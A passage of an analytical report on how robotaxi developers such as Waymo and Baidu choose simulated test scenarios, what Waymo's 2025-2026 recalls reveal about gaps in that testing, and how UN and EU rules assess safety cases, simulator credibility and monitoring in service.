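With no systematic independent testing, robotaxi companies decide for themselves what to simulate. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, operates in 15 US cities (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Its publications explain more clearly what it can simulate than how it chooses scenarios. Its recall reports to US regulators add details about faults that remained despite its testing.

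### Waymo's four kinds of simulated test

| Test | Where the scenarios come from | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Recorded drives | Real sensor data, but traffic that cannot react |
| Altered drive | Recorded drives with a new route, road layout, weather or other road users | Generated camera and lidar data |
| Collision-avoidance test | Human crash data, Waymo's own driving and expert judgement | Sensor data recorded on roads or a test track, or simulated |
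| Invented scene | Written descriptions of rare events | Generated camera and lidar data |

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says replay alone is insufficient. Replay is still the cheapest way to check whether new perception software recognises what the old version missed, because it uses real images that already exist. Waymo probably uses replay this way but does not say so.

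An AI program called the Waymo Critic looks for bad driving on the road and in simulation. It checks safety, compliance with traffic law, smoothness and comfort, while engineers handle the most complex cases. Flagged drives would be an obvious starting point for new tests, but Waymo does not explain how they become scenarios. The Critic can flag only behaviour that its designers taught it to treat as bad.

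Altered drives are useful for "what if" questions, such as whether the car could safely have kept going where it gave way. In one example Waymo published, the simulation follows a real event and then switches to generated camera and lidar images. This could save a lot of computing, because if the switch comes 15 seconds into a 20-second scene, only a quarter of the images have to be generated.

### Tests built from human crashes

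*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes Waymo's tests for conflicts that another road user starts and that require urgent braking or swerving. The conflicts come from human crash data, Waymo's own driving and experts who know the roads and conditions where the service operates.

Waymo's simulated robotaxi has to do at least as well as a model of a human driver who is unimpaired and always watching the conflict. This is a stricter standard than matching the average driver, who is sometimes tired or looking at a phone. Waymo compares how often the robotaxi and the modeled driver crash and how likely their crashes are to cause serious injury.

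Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2022) applied the same comparison to reconstructed fatal crashes, replacing the driver who had to react with Waymo's software. The software avoided 75 percent of the collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 93 percent, compared with 62.5 percent and 84 percent for the model driver. Waymo's own researchers produced these results from a small number of crashes, using software that is now several years old.

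Waymo has since built another virtual human driver, ReD, which it likened to a behavioural crash dummy (Dent, 2026, *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis*).

Crash data help testers choose scenarios because they show which conflicts are common and which injure people. But the data record human drivers' mistakes, and software can make different ones. The tests also start with someone else's error, so they are not designed to find cases where the robotaxi creates the danger, for example by driving into a closed lane.

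### The Waymo World Model

Waymo's world model, presented in February 2026, is based on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind trained on a large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. The original videos contain many things Waymo's cars have never recorded, so the model can generate a tornado, an elephant or a car-sized tumbleweed on the road.

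Engineers can control a scene by setting the ego vehicle's movements, by arranging the road, traffic lights and other road users, or by describing the weather, the time of day or a whole scene in words. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded in the same place. Waymo considers this the most realistic option because the scene comes from actual footage. The lidar data are still a guess, because a dashcam doesn't measure distance.

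Long scenes take more computing, and their quality is harder to keep stable, as with OmniDreams. Waymo has a more efficient variant for such scenes, including a negotiation in a narrow lane and a drive around a vehicle stopped on a freeway. Waymo claims a "dramatic reduction in compute" but gives no processor times, scene lengths or measurements of image quality, so outsiders cannot calculate how many more tests the variant allows or how much fidelity it loses.

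Waymo also gives no figures for how closely its software's behaviour in generated scenes matches its behaviour on the road. Its examples show that the model can generate a scene with an elephant, but not that a car that brakes in that scene would brake for a real elephant.

### What tens of billions of simulated miles could consist of

In August 2026, Waymo reported more than 200 million driverless miles. It also wrote that the Critic examines the millions of miles its cars drive each week "(and tens of billions in simulation)". The simulation figure could be weekly or a total.

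Either way, Waymo can hardly have generated camera images for most of them. Take 20 billion miles at 25 miles per hour, which is 800 million hours of driving. At the 2.5 GPU-hours per simulated hour that OmniDreams needs for four cameras:

800 million hours × 2.5 = 2 billion GPU-hours

If Waymo simulated that distance every week, it would need about 12 million processors running continuously. If the figure is a total, generating the images would still take 1,000 processors about 230 years. Waymo uses different hardware and a different model, but a model ten times as efficient would not change the conclusion. At Gigaflow's speed, by contrast, the same hours of driving would take about 17,000 GPU-hours, not counting the computation for Waymo's driving software.

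Waymo therefore probably uses object lists or recorded sensor data for most of its simulated miles, and generated images for only a small share of tests. This is an inference from the amount of computing each method needs, because Waymo does not break down its simulated miles by fidelity.

### Baidu's Apollo World

Baidu, which runs China's largest robotaxi service, Apollo Go, presented its own world model, Apollo World, in November 2026. It can simulate up to 100,000 kilometres of driving a day, roughly what one test car with a safety driver covers in three years, according to Reuters' *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026). The model generates camera and lidar data, and the simulated cars and pedestrians react to the vehicle under test.

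That distance is 62,000 miles, about as far as Kalra and Paddock's fleet of 100 cars drives in a day. At that rate, Apollo World would need about 390 years to simulate their 8.8 billion miles. A system this slow cannot be used to establish safety by distance, so it is useful only if somebody chooses what it simulates.

Baidu does not state how much hardware Apollo World uses. At 40 kilometres per hour, 100,000 kilometres a day is 2,500 hours of driving. If Apollo World's computing needs are similar to OmniDreams', this would take about 260 data-centre processors. Baidu could then simulate more by renting more processors, but even at ten times the daily distance, simulating the 8.8 billion miles would take 39 years.

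Lucia (2026) reports in *Baidu Tests a New Way to Train Robotaxis* that each new version of Baidu's driving model requires, on average, more than 700,000 kilometres of road tests. Apollo World could simulate that distance in a week. It is unclear whether a simulated kilometre can replace a real one, and Baidu has not published a comparison of the two.

Baidu's Apollo World extracts "high-value" situations from the fleet's driving, turns them into repeatable tests and adds situations that no car has met, according to Gasgoo's *Let AI Train AI, Baidu First Reveals Apollo World Model* (2026). The fleet has driven more than 350 million kilometres in 28 cities, but Baidu does not define what makes a situation from that driving valuable.

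Apollo World simulates complete trips as well as single manoeuvres. A trip can expose faults that build up, such as a poor choice of lane that leaves the car stuck two junctions later. But trips use more simulated distance than short scenes, and most of each trip would be uneventful. With 100,000 kilometres a day, Baidu could simulate 10,000 trips of 10 kilometres or 450,000 scenes of 20 seconds.

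### How to rank the candidates

Four considerations recur in these descriptions: how badly people could be hurt, how often the situation occurs, how new it is to the system, and whether a software change could have affected it. Neither company publishes the weight it gives to each. A simple way to combine them is:

priority = encounters per million miles × harm per failure × chance of finding an unknown fault / GPU-hours

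Novelty and software changes both raise the chance of finding an unknown fault. The following numbers are invented:

| Use case | Encounters per million miles | Harm per failure | Chance of an unknown fault | GPU-hours | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car cuts in, software unchanged | 500 | 1 | 0.1% | 10 | 0.05 |
| Stopped school bus, after a change to prediction | 20 | 10 | 5% | 10 | 1 |
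| Flooded road, with generated images | 0.1 | 10 | 20% | 100 | 0.002 |
| Flooded road, with an object list | 0.1 | 10 | 20% | 1 | 0.2 |

The school bus ranks first because the software has changed in a way that could affect it. The common cut-in ranks low because earlier tests have left little to discover. The flooded road is too rare to justify generating images, but it ranks above the cut-in when the test works without them and the planner is given a warning that there may be deep water ahead. The last row slightly overrates this test, which cannot find faults in detecting the water.

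Rare events also matter more as a fleet grows. A company whose cars drive 2 million miles a week would encounter the flooded road every five weeks on average. Floods also cluster, so after a heavy storm, many cars running the same software may encounter one on the same day.

The World Engine research project offers a more explicit procedure than either company. Researchers from the University of Hong Kong, Huawei and Tsinghua University look for safety-critical moments in recorded drives, rebuild them as scenes in which traffic can react, and generate similar but not identical versions. DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), a commentary on world models and construction zones, suggests applying this to a car that has entered a closed lane by varying its speed, the placement of the cones, the behaviour of nearby cars and the type of closure. Because the procedure starts from failures and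 near-failures that have already occurred, it uses little computing time on harmless traffic, but it needs a first example from real driving.

### Five recalls in a year

A robotaxi recall usually means a software update or a limit on where the car may drive, since the company owns the cars. The numbers below come from Waymo's filings with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and press reports on the November recalls.

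| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped, then drove on while the bus still showed its stop signals | Software update |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed down for possibly impassable water but did not stop | Limits on where and when cars drive |
| Freeway construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered construction zones and drove at speed | Software update |
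| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered and continued in closed lanes | No freeway driving |
| Manual traffic control, November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | Software update |

The number of vehicles recalled reflects the size of the fleet, not the number of failures. Waymo lists one incident in the flood report, but all cars with the affected software had the same weakness.

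A software update caused the fault in how Waymo's cars responded to school buses, as Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had long had a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After the change, the software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make it drive on. Waymo noticed the first case on 22 September and began installing a correction on 5 November. The cars received 12 citations but had no collisions.

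Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped school buses after the update meant to prevent it. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigation board. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Most of the violations it is examining happened after the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

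On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. It detected the water, slowed down and kept going, as Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo did not explain why the software slowed the car instead of stopping it. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads that might flood. NHTSA replied that Waymo still had to describe a final remedy.

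The June recall covers 13 entries into freeway construction zones. Six happened in Phoenix in April, when cars did not recognise signs closing a ramp and drove past them. The other seven happened in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says this happened because the cars wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The update improved recognition, gave construction zones a higher priority and made cars slow down if they might be in one. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

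*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the cars entered closed lanes in 11 more incidents between 1 October and 9 November. Separately, a car tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, noting that the new incidents came after the corrective actions that followed the 18 May incidents. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the ban lasts until Waymo demonstrates an effective correction. Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide and was still working on a remedy when it filed the November recall.

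The other November recall followed a collision. A Waymo car had obeyed a police officer's hand signals, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo completed the software update on 6 November, before filing the recall.

### Why the tests did not prevent these failures

Waymo knew that flooding was a hazard, since the scenes it published with its world model in February included a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with floating furniture. About ten weeks later, a real car drove into a flooded road. Apart from the water, the two situations have little in common. In a cul-de-sac, a car drives slowly and has an obvious reason to turn back. On a 40-mile-per-hour road, it has to judge sooner whether the water is too deep, and stopping may be dangerous if there is traffic behind.

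It would be easy to conclude that Waymo had tested the cul-de-sac and forgotten the main road. The filing doesn't show this. At least four histories fit the same incident:

| What may have happened before the incident | What needs to change |
|---|---|
| Nobody simulated a flood on a faster road | The choice of scenarios |
| The simulated car stopped, but the real one did not | The simulator's fidelity |
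| The simulated car slowed down, and the test counted this as a pass | The pass criterion |
| The test failed, but the fault seemed too rare to delay a release | The ranking of faults |

Only Waymo's test records could distinguish them. Waymo presented the published flood scene as an example of what the model can generate, so the scene does not prove that the driving software was ever formally tested on a flood.

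The filings are more informative about which parts of the driving system were at fault. In the flood, perception had detected water that might be impassable, so the fault was at least partly in how the software responded. More realistic images might have tested the software's depth estimate, but a low-fidelity simulator could have tested whether the car stops when the depth is uncertain. The school-bus fault was in prediction and priorities. An object-list simulation that included the bus's lights and stop arm could probably have reproduced the fault if the simulation ran long enough for the car to start moving again.

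The school-bus case also illustrates Zhao and colleagues' warning about software updates. The feature that protects priority vehicles had caused no such problem until Waymo changed a different module. A test of either part alone could have passed. To find the fault, engineers would have had to rerun school-bus encounters with the complete planning software after the update, and they had little reason to expect a change in prediction to affect those encounters. The fault may also have been harder to notice on the road because few school buses run in the weeks before an August release.

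The construction-zone failures are less clear because Waymo joined two possible causes with "and/or". The DoNews commentary classes missing a closure sign as a perception failure, and recognising the danger but ranking it too low as a planning failure. Either can put the car in a closed lane. Testing for missed signs requires camera images of worn, tilted or partly hidden signs, while testing how the car ranks hazards requires many arrangements of cones and traffic, which a fast simulator can run without images.

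There are too many such arrangements to test them all, and pairwise testing could miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as a high speed, widely spaced cones and a vehicle close ahead. The 11 incidents after the June update show that either the correction did not cover enough variants or the software failed for a new reason. The only explanation Claims Journal quotes from the company is that unusual circumstances caused them.

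A correction can also cause new faults. Waymo's June update made the software prioritize construction zones over some other freeway hazards, so a car might now respond worse to those hazards. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the University of Michigan call this a seesaw effect, in which training that makes a driving system safer in some scenarios makes it less safe in others. After a change of priorities, engineers therefore have to rerun scenarios without construction zones, which adds tests when the company most wants to resume service.

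Some failures begin outside the driving software. In Austin, the car stopped and sent an appropriate query to a remote assistant, who answered it incorrectly. A simulation in which the remote assistant is always right cannot reproduce this failure, however realistic its images are. Testers could make the simulated assistant answer incorrectly in a share of cases, much as a perception error model removes pedestrians from an object list. They could then check whether the car still waits when it detects a school bus's extended stop arm.

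Safeguards in the car can miss the same problems that tests miss. In August 2026, Waymo described a separate onboard system that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic law, but its cars still entered closed lanes in October and November. If a car had not recognised that a lane was closed, the safety check would also have treated a path along it as legal. Waymo has not published an explanation for these incidents.

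### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's record looks much better when measured by crashes. Rivers reports the company's claim that its cars are involved in 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* gives older company figures of 80 percent fewer injury crashes and 91 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports a claim by Waymo's safety chief that its rate of injury crashes involving pedestrians is 12 times lower than that of human drivers.

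These comparisons come from Waymo, but they are based on real driving, which is stronger evidence than any simulation result in this field. The sample of 200 million miles is far above Kalra and Paddock's minimum of 3.9 million for crashes with injuries, but below their minimum of 275 million for deaths.

A low crash rate and repeated recalls do not contradict each other. Suppose Waymo's cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than people on 99.9 percent of their miles, but ten times as many in the remaining 0.1 percent, such as construction zones. If human drivers crash equally often in both:

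0.999 × 0.05 + 0.001 × 10 ≈ 0.06

The cars would still have 94 percent fewer serious crashes overall, so the average would barely reflect the weakness, even though road workers would be in far more danger than before.

Many of the recalled failures do not appear in crash statistics. Waymo reported no collisions in the school-bus violations covered by the 2025 recall or in the 11 closed-lane incidents. But even if those 11 incidents had been independent, the absence of collisions would be compatible with a collision in up to 24 percent of entries into closed lanes, at 95 percent confidence. They were not fully independent, since several cars entered the same closure.

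Human drivers break these rules too. In Austin, five other vehicles passed the same school bus. Waymo's safety board considered how often people pass school buses illegally when it decided on the school-bus recall. That comparison helps to judge the overall risk, but it is less useful for choosing tests, because a fault in Waymo's software can recur at any stop the fleet passes until an update removes it, while a driver who misreads a stop arm endangers only the children at that stop.

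## What regulators accept in place of full coverage

The first worldwide rules for self-driving vehicles require a developer to explain why the vehicle is safe enough, support the explanation with tests, and monitor the vehicle once it is on the road. They do not set a number of scenarios or miles to test. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body known as WP.29, approved the rules on 24 June 2026.

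WP.29 passed identical requirements under two treaties, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Under the first, a 1958 treaty with 62 parties, a manufacturer whose vehicle is approved in one country can sell it in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China do not belong to that treaty and voted for the rules under the second, a 1998 treaty that does not oblige countries to recognise one another's approvals.

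The 1958 version is not yet in force. Under a notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, the parties have six months, until the end of January 2027, to object to the draft, numbered 185. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them, meaning at least 13, object. If adopted, it takes effect the same day.

### The safety case and how authorities check it

The main document is the *safety case*. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, describes it as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. In one part, the developer might claim that the car avoids collisions when another vehicle cuts in, and support the claim with track tests, simulated runs, and evidence that the simulator is accurate for cut-ins. An assessor can then challenge each step of the argument separately.

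The UN rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on fixed tests with pass marks, as a Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 in March (session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026)). The European Union has had a rule with the same main parts since 2022. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out how authorities check each one:

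| What the manufacturer provides | What the authority does |
|---|---|
| A safety concept, similar to a safety case | Reviews the documents and spot-checks whether the vehicle matches them |
| A safety management system, meaning procedures for design, testing and correcting faults | Audits the system and issues a certificate for up to three years |
| A vehicle for track and road tests | Carries out or witnesses a minimum set of tests and chooses speeds, positions and other values |
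| Monitoring in service | Receives reports of safety-relevant events |

The EU rule requires "sufficient test coverage" but sets no percentage, so the authority has to judge what is sufficient. The rule is more specific about the comparison with human driving, where the manufacturer has to show that the system does not increase risk overall or in any safety-relevant scenario. A robotaxi that was much safer than people on average but worse in construction zones would not meet this requirement.

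EU countries also let a manufacturer register no more than 1,500 fully automated vehicles of one type a year under such an approval, so registering a fleet as large as the 4,488 cars Waymo recalled would take three years. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares to lift this cap, starting with cars that park themselves.

US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, without prior federal approval. The US vote for the UN rules does not change this by itself. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country in the 1998 treaty is expected to begin adopting all or part of such a regulation, but may decline if it gives its reasons in writing. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, safety management and work zones, and is taking comments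 until 31 July 2027. Neither the vote nor the guidance update requires a developer to submit a safety case before its cars carry passengers.

### Which scenarios count

Urban driving involves too many possible scenarios to test them all, but three limits reduce them to a set that an authority can discuss. The first is the operational design domain, the conditions in which the manufacturer chooses to let the car drive itself. If the domain excludes snow, the car still has to recognise when snow starts to fall and stop safely. A narrower domain therefore requires fewer driving tests but more tests of whether the car detects conditions outside it.

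The other two limits come from ISO 34502, a 2022 international standard for scenario-based safety evaluation. Under this standard, an automated car should not cause accidents that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. "Foreseeable" excludes events that nobody could expect a developer to consider, and "preventable" excludes collisions that even a competent and careful driver could not have avoided.

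Foreseeability depends partly on data. Under the EU rule, manufacturers have to support their assumptions with evidence such as recorded driving and accident data, but should not limit critical scenarios to values already observed. Recordings alone would leave large gaps. A kind of cut-in missing from the 11,701 examples that the Michigan group extracted from a public dataset could still account for up to one cut-in in 3,900, at 95 percent confidence. Mistakes by remote assistants also count as foreseeable in the EU, so a developer there would have to consider a wrong answer like the one Waymo's car received in Austin.

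### A cut-in, worked through

Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 50 kilometres per hour when a car doing 20 pulls out of a queue in the next lane. This is clearly foreseeable. Whether the collision is preventable depends on the *time to collision*, the gap divided by the difference in speed. The EU rule requires the robotaxi to avoid the collision if the time to collision, once the other car is 30 centimetres into the lane, is above this threshold:

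threshold = v / (2β) + ρ + τ / 2

Here v is the speed difference, β the braking deceleration, ρ the delay before braking starts and τ the time the brakes take to reach full force. For a car with belted passengers, the rule assumes 6 metres per second squared, 0.1 seconds and 0.3 seconds. With a speed difference of 30 kilometres per hour, or 8.3 metres per second:

8.3 / 12 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.94 seconds

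At that speed difference, 0.94 seconds corresponds to a gap of 7.9 metres. The requirement applies only if the other car was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

A delay of 0.1 seconds is far too short for a person. If a careful driver needs one second to start braking and then brakes equally hard, the threshold rises to 1.84 seconds, or 15.4 metres. The two yardsticks give different results for the same manoeuvre:

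| Gap at the cut-in | Could the careful driver avoid a collision? | Does the EU rule require the robotaxi to avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 metres | Yes | Yes |
| 10 metres | No | Yes |
| 6 metres | No | No |

The result is sensitive to the assumed one-second delay. With half a second, the careful driver needs only 11.2 metres. The UN rules do not settle such differences. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposed clarification describes the competent and careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would be asked to explain how they apply it, and no single approach would be presumed better. One manufacturer could therefore set the threshold at 11 metres and another at 15, and an assessor would have to decide whether both explanations are good enough.

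The calculation also takes the robotaxi's speed as given. A careful driver who saw a stationary or slow queue might already have slowed to 30 kilometres per hour. The speed difference would then be 10 kilometres per hour, and a gap of 3.8 metres would be enough even with a one-second delay, so the 6-metre cut-in would have been preventable. The EU rule separately requires anticipatory driving but does not specify how much a car should slow down. A simulation that starts at the cut-in cannot test whether the car would have slowed down beforehand, whatever its fidelity.

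The rule applies its thresholds in all environmental conditions, but a car cannot brake at 6 metres per second squared on ice. The manufacturer would have to exclude icy roads or justify different values.

For self-parking cars, the 2026 amendment replaces the threshold with a requirement to avoid hitting anything in the car's path. A car can meet this requirement only by driving slowly. With the same braking values, it needs 7.9 metres to stop from the maximum permitted speed of 30 kilometres per hour, but 1.3 metres from 10 kilometres per hour.

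### How accurate a simulator has to be

Regulators accept simulation as evidence, especially for scenarios that are hard to stage, if the simulator passes a *credibility assessment*. In the EU, the manufacturer must state what the simulator is for, show that it is valid for the scenario and compare its results with physical tests. Simulation cannot replace the minimum set of track and road tests.

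A simulator is therefore assessed for its use in supporting a particular claim. One that supplies true object positions could be accepted as evidence that the car brakes in time once it has detected another car cutting in, but not that its cameras detect that car in low sun.

A few physical tests can show how much error to allow for. Suppose a developer stages 20 cut-ins on a track, repeats them in a simulator and compares the smallest distance between the two cars. In this invented example, the simulated distance is 0.3 metres too large on average, and the error varies with a standard deviation of 0.4 metres. The developer could subtract the average error and two standard deviations:

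required distance in simulation = 0.3 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.1 metres

The developer can then simulate 100,000 variations, accept those in which the cars stay at least 1.1 metres apart, and retest the rest in a more precise simulator or on the track. With a cruder simulator whose error has a standard deviation of 1.2 metres, the required distance rises to 2.7 metres, and more runs need a second check. Low fidelity is therefore acceptable only when the cars stay well apart.

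Even if the error stayed within the margin in all 20 comparisons, it could exceed the margin in up to 14 percent of cut-ins, at 95 percent confidence. With 100 comparisons, that upper limit falls to 3 percent. Both figures assume that the developer chose the track tests at random from the conditions it simulates. Tests on a dry road at 50 kilometres per hour reveal little about the error on a wet road at 90.

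Regulators have not agreed on how large such margins should be. They are discussing whether simulation could replace some physical tests in other vehicle regulations, with the new UN rules as one model for this. A meeting summary on GlobalAutoRegs lists credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins among the open issues.

### When to stop testing

Even with a perfectly accurate simulator, a developer would not know when the tests are sufficient. Zhao and colleagues argue that scenario-based testing has no sound stopping rule. A developer cannot work out from 100 percent coverage how likely the car is to crash in the next scenario it meets.

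Selected scenarios do not always find faults faster than ordinary driving. Suppose a fault affects only one of 100 scenario types, and the developer gives each type 1 percent of the tests. If that type makes up 0.1 percent of real traffic, it comes up ten times as often in the tests as in ordinary driving. If it makes up 10 percent, it comes up ten times as often in ordinary driving. A developer who does not know how often each type occurs in traffic cannot tell which method would find the fault faster.

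The remedy that Zhao and colleagues propose is to base the decision to stop on their probability of failure per scenario. Grouped by scenario type, it is:

probability of failure = sum over all scenario types of (share of traffic × failure rate within that type)

A developer would continue until this probability, including its uncertainty, was below an agreed limit. The invented numbers below show why that is difficult:

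| Scenario type | Share of traffic | Failure rate | Failures per million scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 97.9% | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 |
| Cut-ins | 2% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 |
| Types missing from the list | 0.1% | Unknown | 0 to 1,000 |

Further cut-in tests could remove at most 0.2 failures per million, while the unlisted scenario types could contribute thousands of times as many. The developer would therefore learn more by looking for unlisted types. The formula shows this, but it does not give the failure rate for those types.

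Zhao and colleagues also propose a statistical check on simulators. The failure rates in simulation and on the road should differ by less than a chosen tolerance, with a chosen level of confidence. Their example uses near misses, a tolerance of 2 percentage points and 95 percent confidence:

| | Simulated near misses | Simulated rate | Confidence that the rates agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| First simulator | 45 in 2,000 | 2.3% | 83% |
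| Same simulator, more runs | 102 in 4,000 | 2.6% | 91% |
| Improved simulator | 58 in 2,000 | 2.9% | Just over 95% |

All three rows use the same road data, with 17 near misses in 500 scenarios, or 3.4 percent. Only the improved simulator passes. The developer then runs it 50,000 times and gets a near-miss rate of 2.83 percent, with a margin of error of 0.15 percentage points.

That margin applies only to the simulated rate. The margin around the real rate, estimated from the 500 road scenarios, is about 1.6 points, more than ten times as wide, and further simulation does not narrow it. The problem is worse for crashes. A sample of 500 road scenarios will almost certainly contain none, so a simulator that wrongly produces no crashes would appear to match it perfectly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and say that developers also need evidence about the quality of the simulator's physics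 and software, but they leave a method for combining the two kinds of evidence to future work.

Rates can also match when different scenarios fail. The check treats false alarms and missed hazards alike, although a false alarm wastes engineers' time and a missed hazard can kill someone.

### What monitoring in service can add

Regulators rely on in-service monitoring to deal with the uncertainty that remains at approval. Under the EU rule, if a manufacturer departs from the standard scenario values, data from vehicles in service must support its assumptions. Unlike a set of selected scenarios, monitoring covers situations in the proportions in which they occur in real traffic, including those that nobody listed.

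How quickly that evidence accumulates depends on fleet size and how rare the event is. The EU rule's suggested limit is one death per 10 million hours of operation, although manufacturers may justify another measure. To show with 95 percent confidence that it meets this limit, a fleet would have to drive 30 million hours without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night would need 34 years. A fleet of 1,500 approved cars, each driving ten hours a day, would need five and a half years, and the developer would have changed the software many times by then.

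The same fleet would expose a very dangerous system sooner. At ten times the suggested death rate, the fleet would cause about five deaths in its first year, too many to attribute to chance. At twice the rate, it would cause about one death a year instead of one every two years, and the difference could go undetected for a long time. Limiting the number of vehicles reduces the harm in the meantime but also slows the collection of evidence.

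Near misses accumulate faster than crashes, and the European Commission has proposed safety indicators based on them, described in October 2026 working papers on GlobalAutoRegs. In a US dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the distance to the vehicle ahead could be used to pick out the crash from a pair of one crash and one normal drive 88 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. However, the dataset records human drivers, and software may crash without the same warning signs.

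Some failures also leave no obvious trace in the car. The EU rule requires a car to record events such as emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions and system failures, together with the software version. But a car that does not recognise a closed lane may drive along it without triggering a record. Manufacturers also have to use outside sources, which may include police reports and complaints.

Finding a fault is only useful if the correction works. In Waymo's recalls, monitoring detected dangerous behaviour, but similar incidents continued after the updates. The Commission's October proposals would add a recovery plan for fleet-wide faults and a clearer path from reported incidents to a review of the approval. The UK found that the UN rules define a "critical occurrence" inconsistently and contain some requirements without a method for assessing them.

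Monitoring would be a stronger check if safety cases included the kind of estimate Zhao and colleagues propose. If a developer predicts three near misses per 1,000 cut-ins and the fleet records six, the authority can see that the safety case was wrong and reconsider the approval. With only a claim that the car handles cut-ins safely, the authority has to decide after the fact how many near misses are too many.
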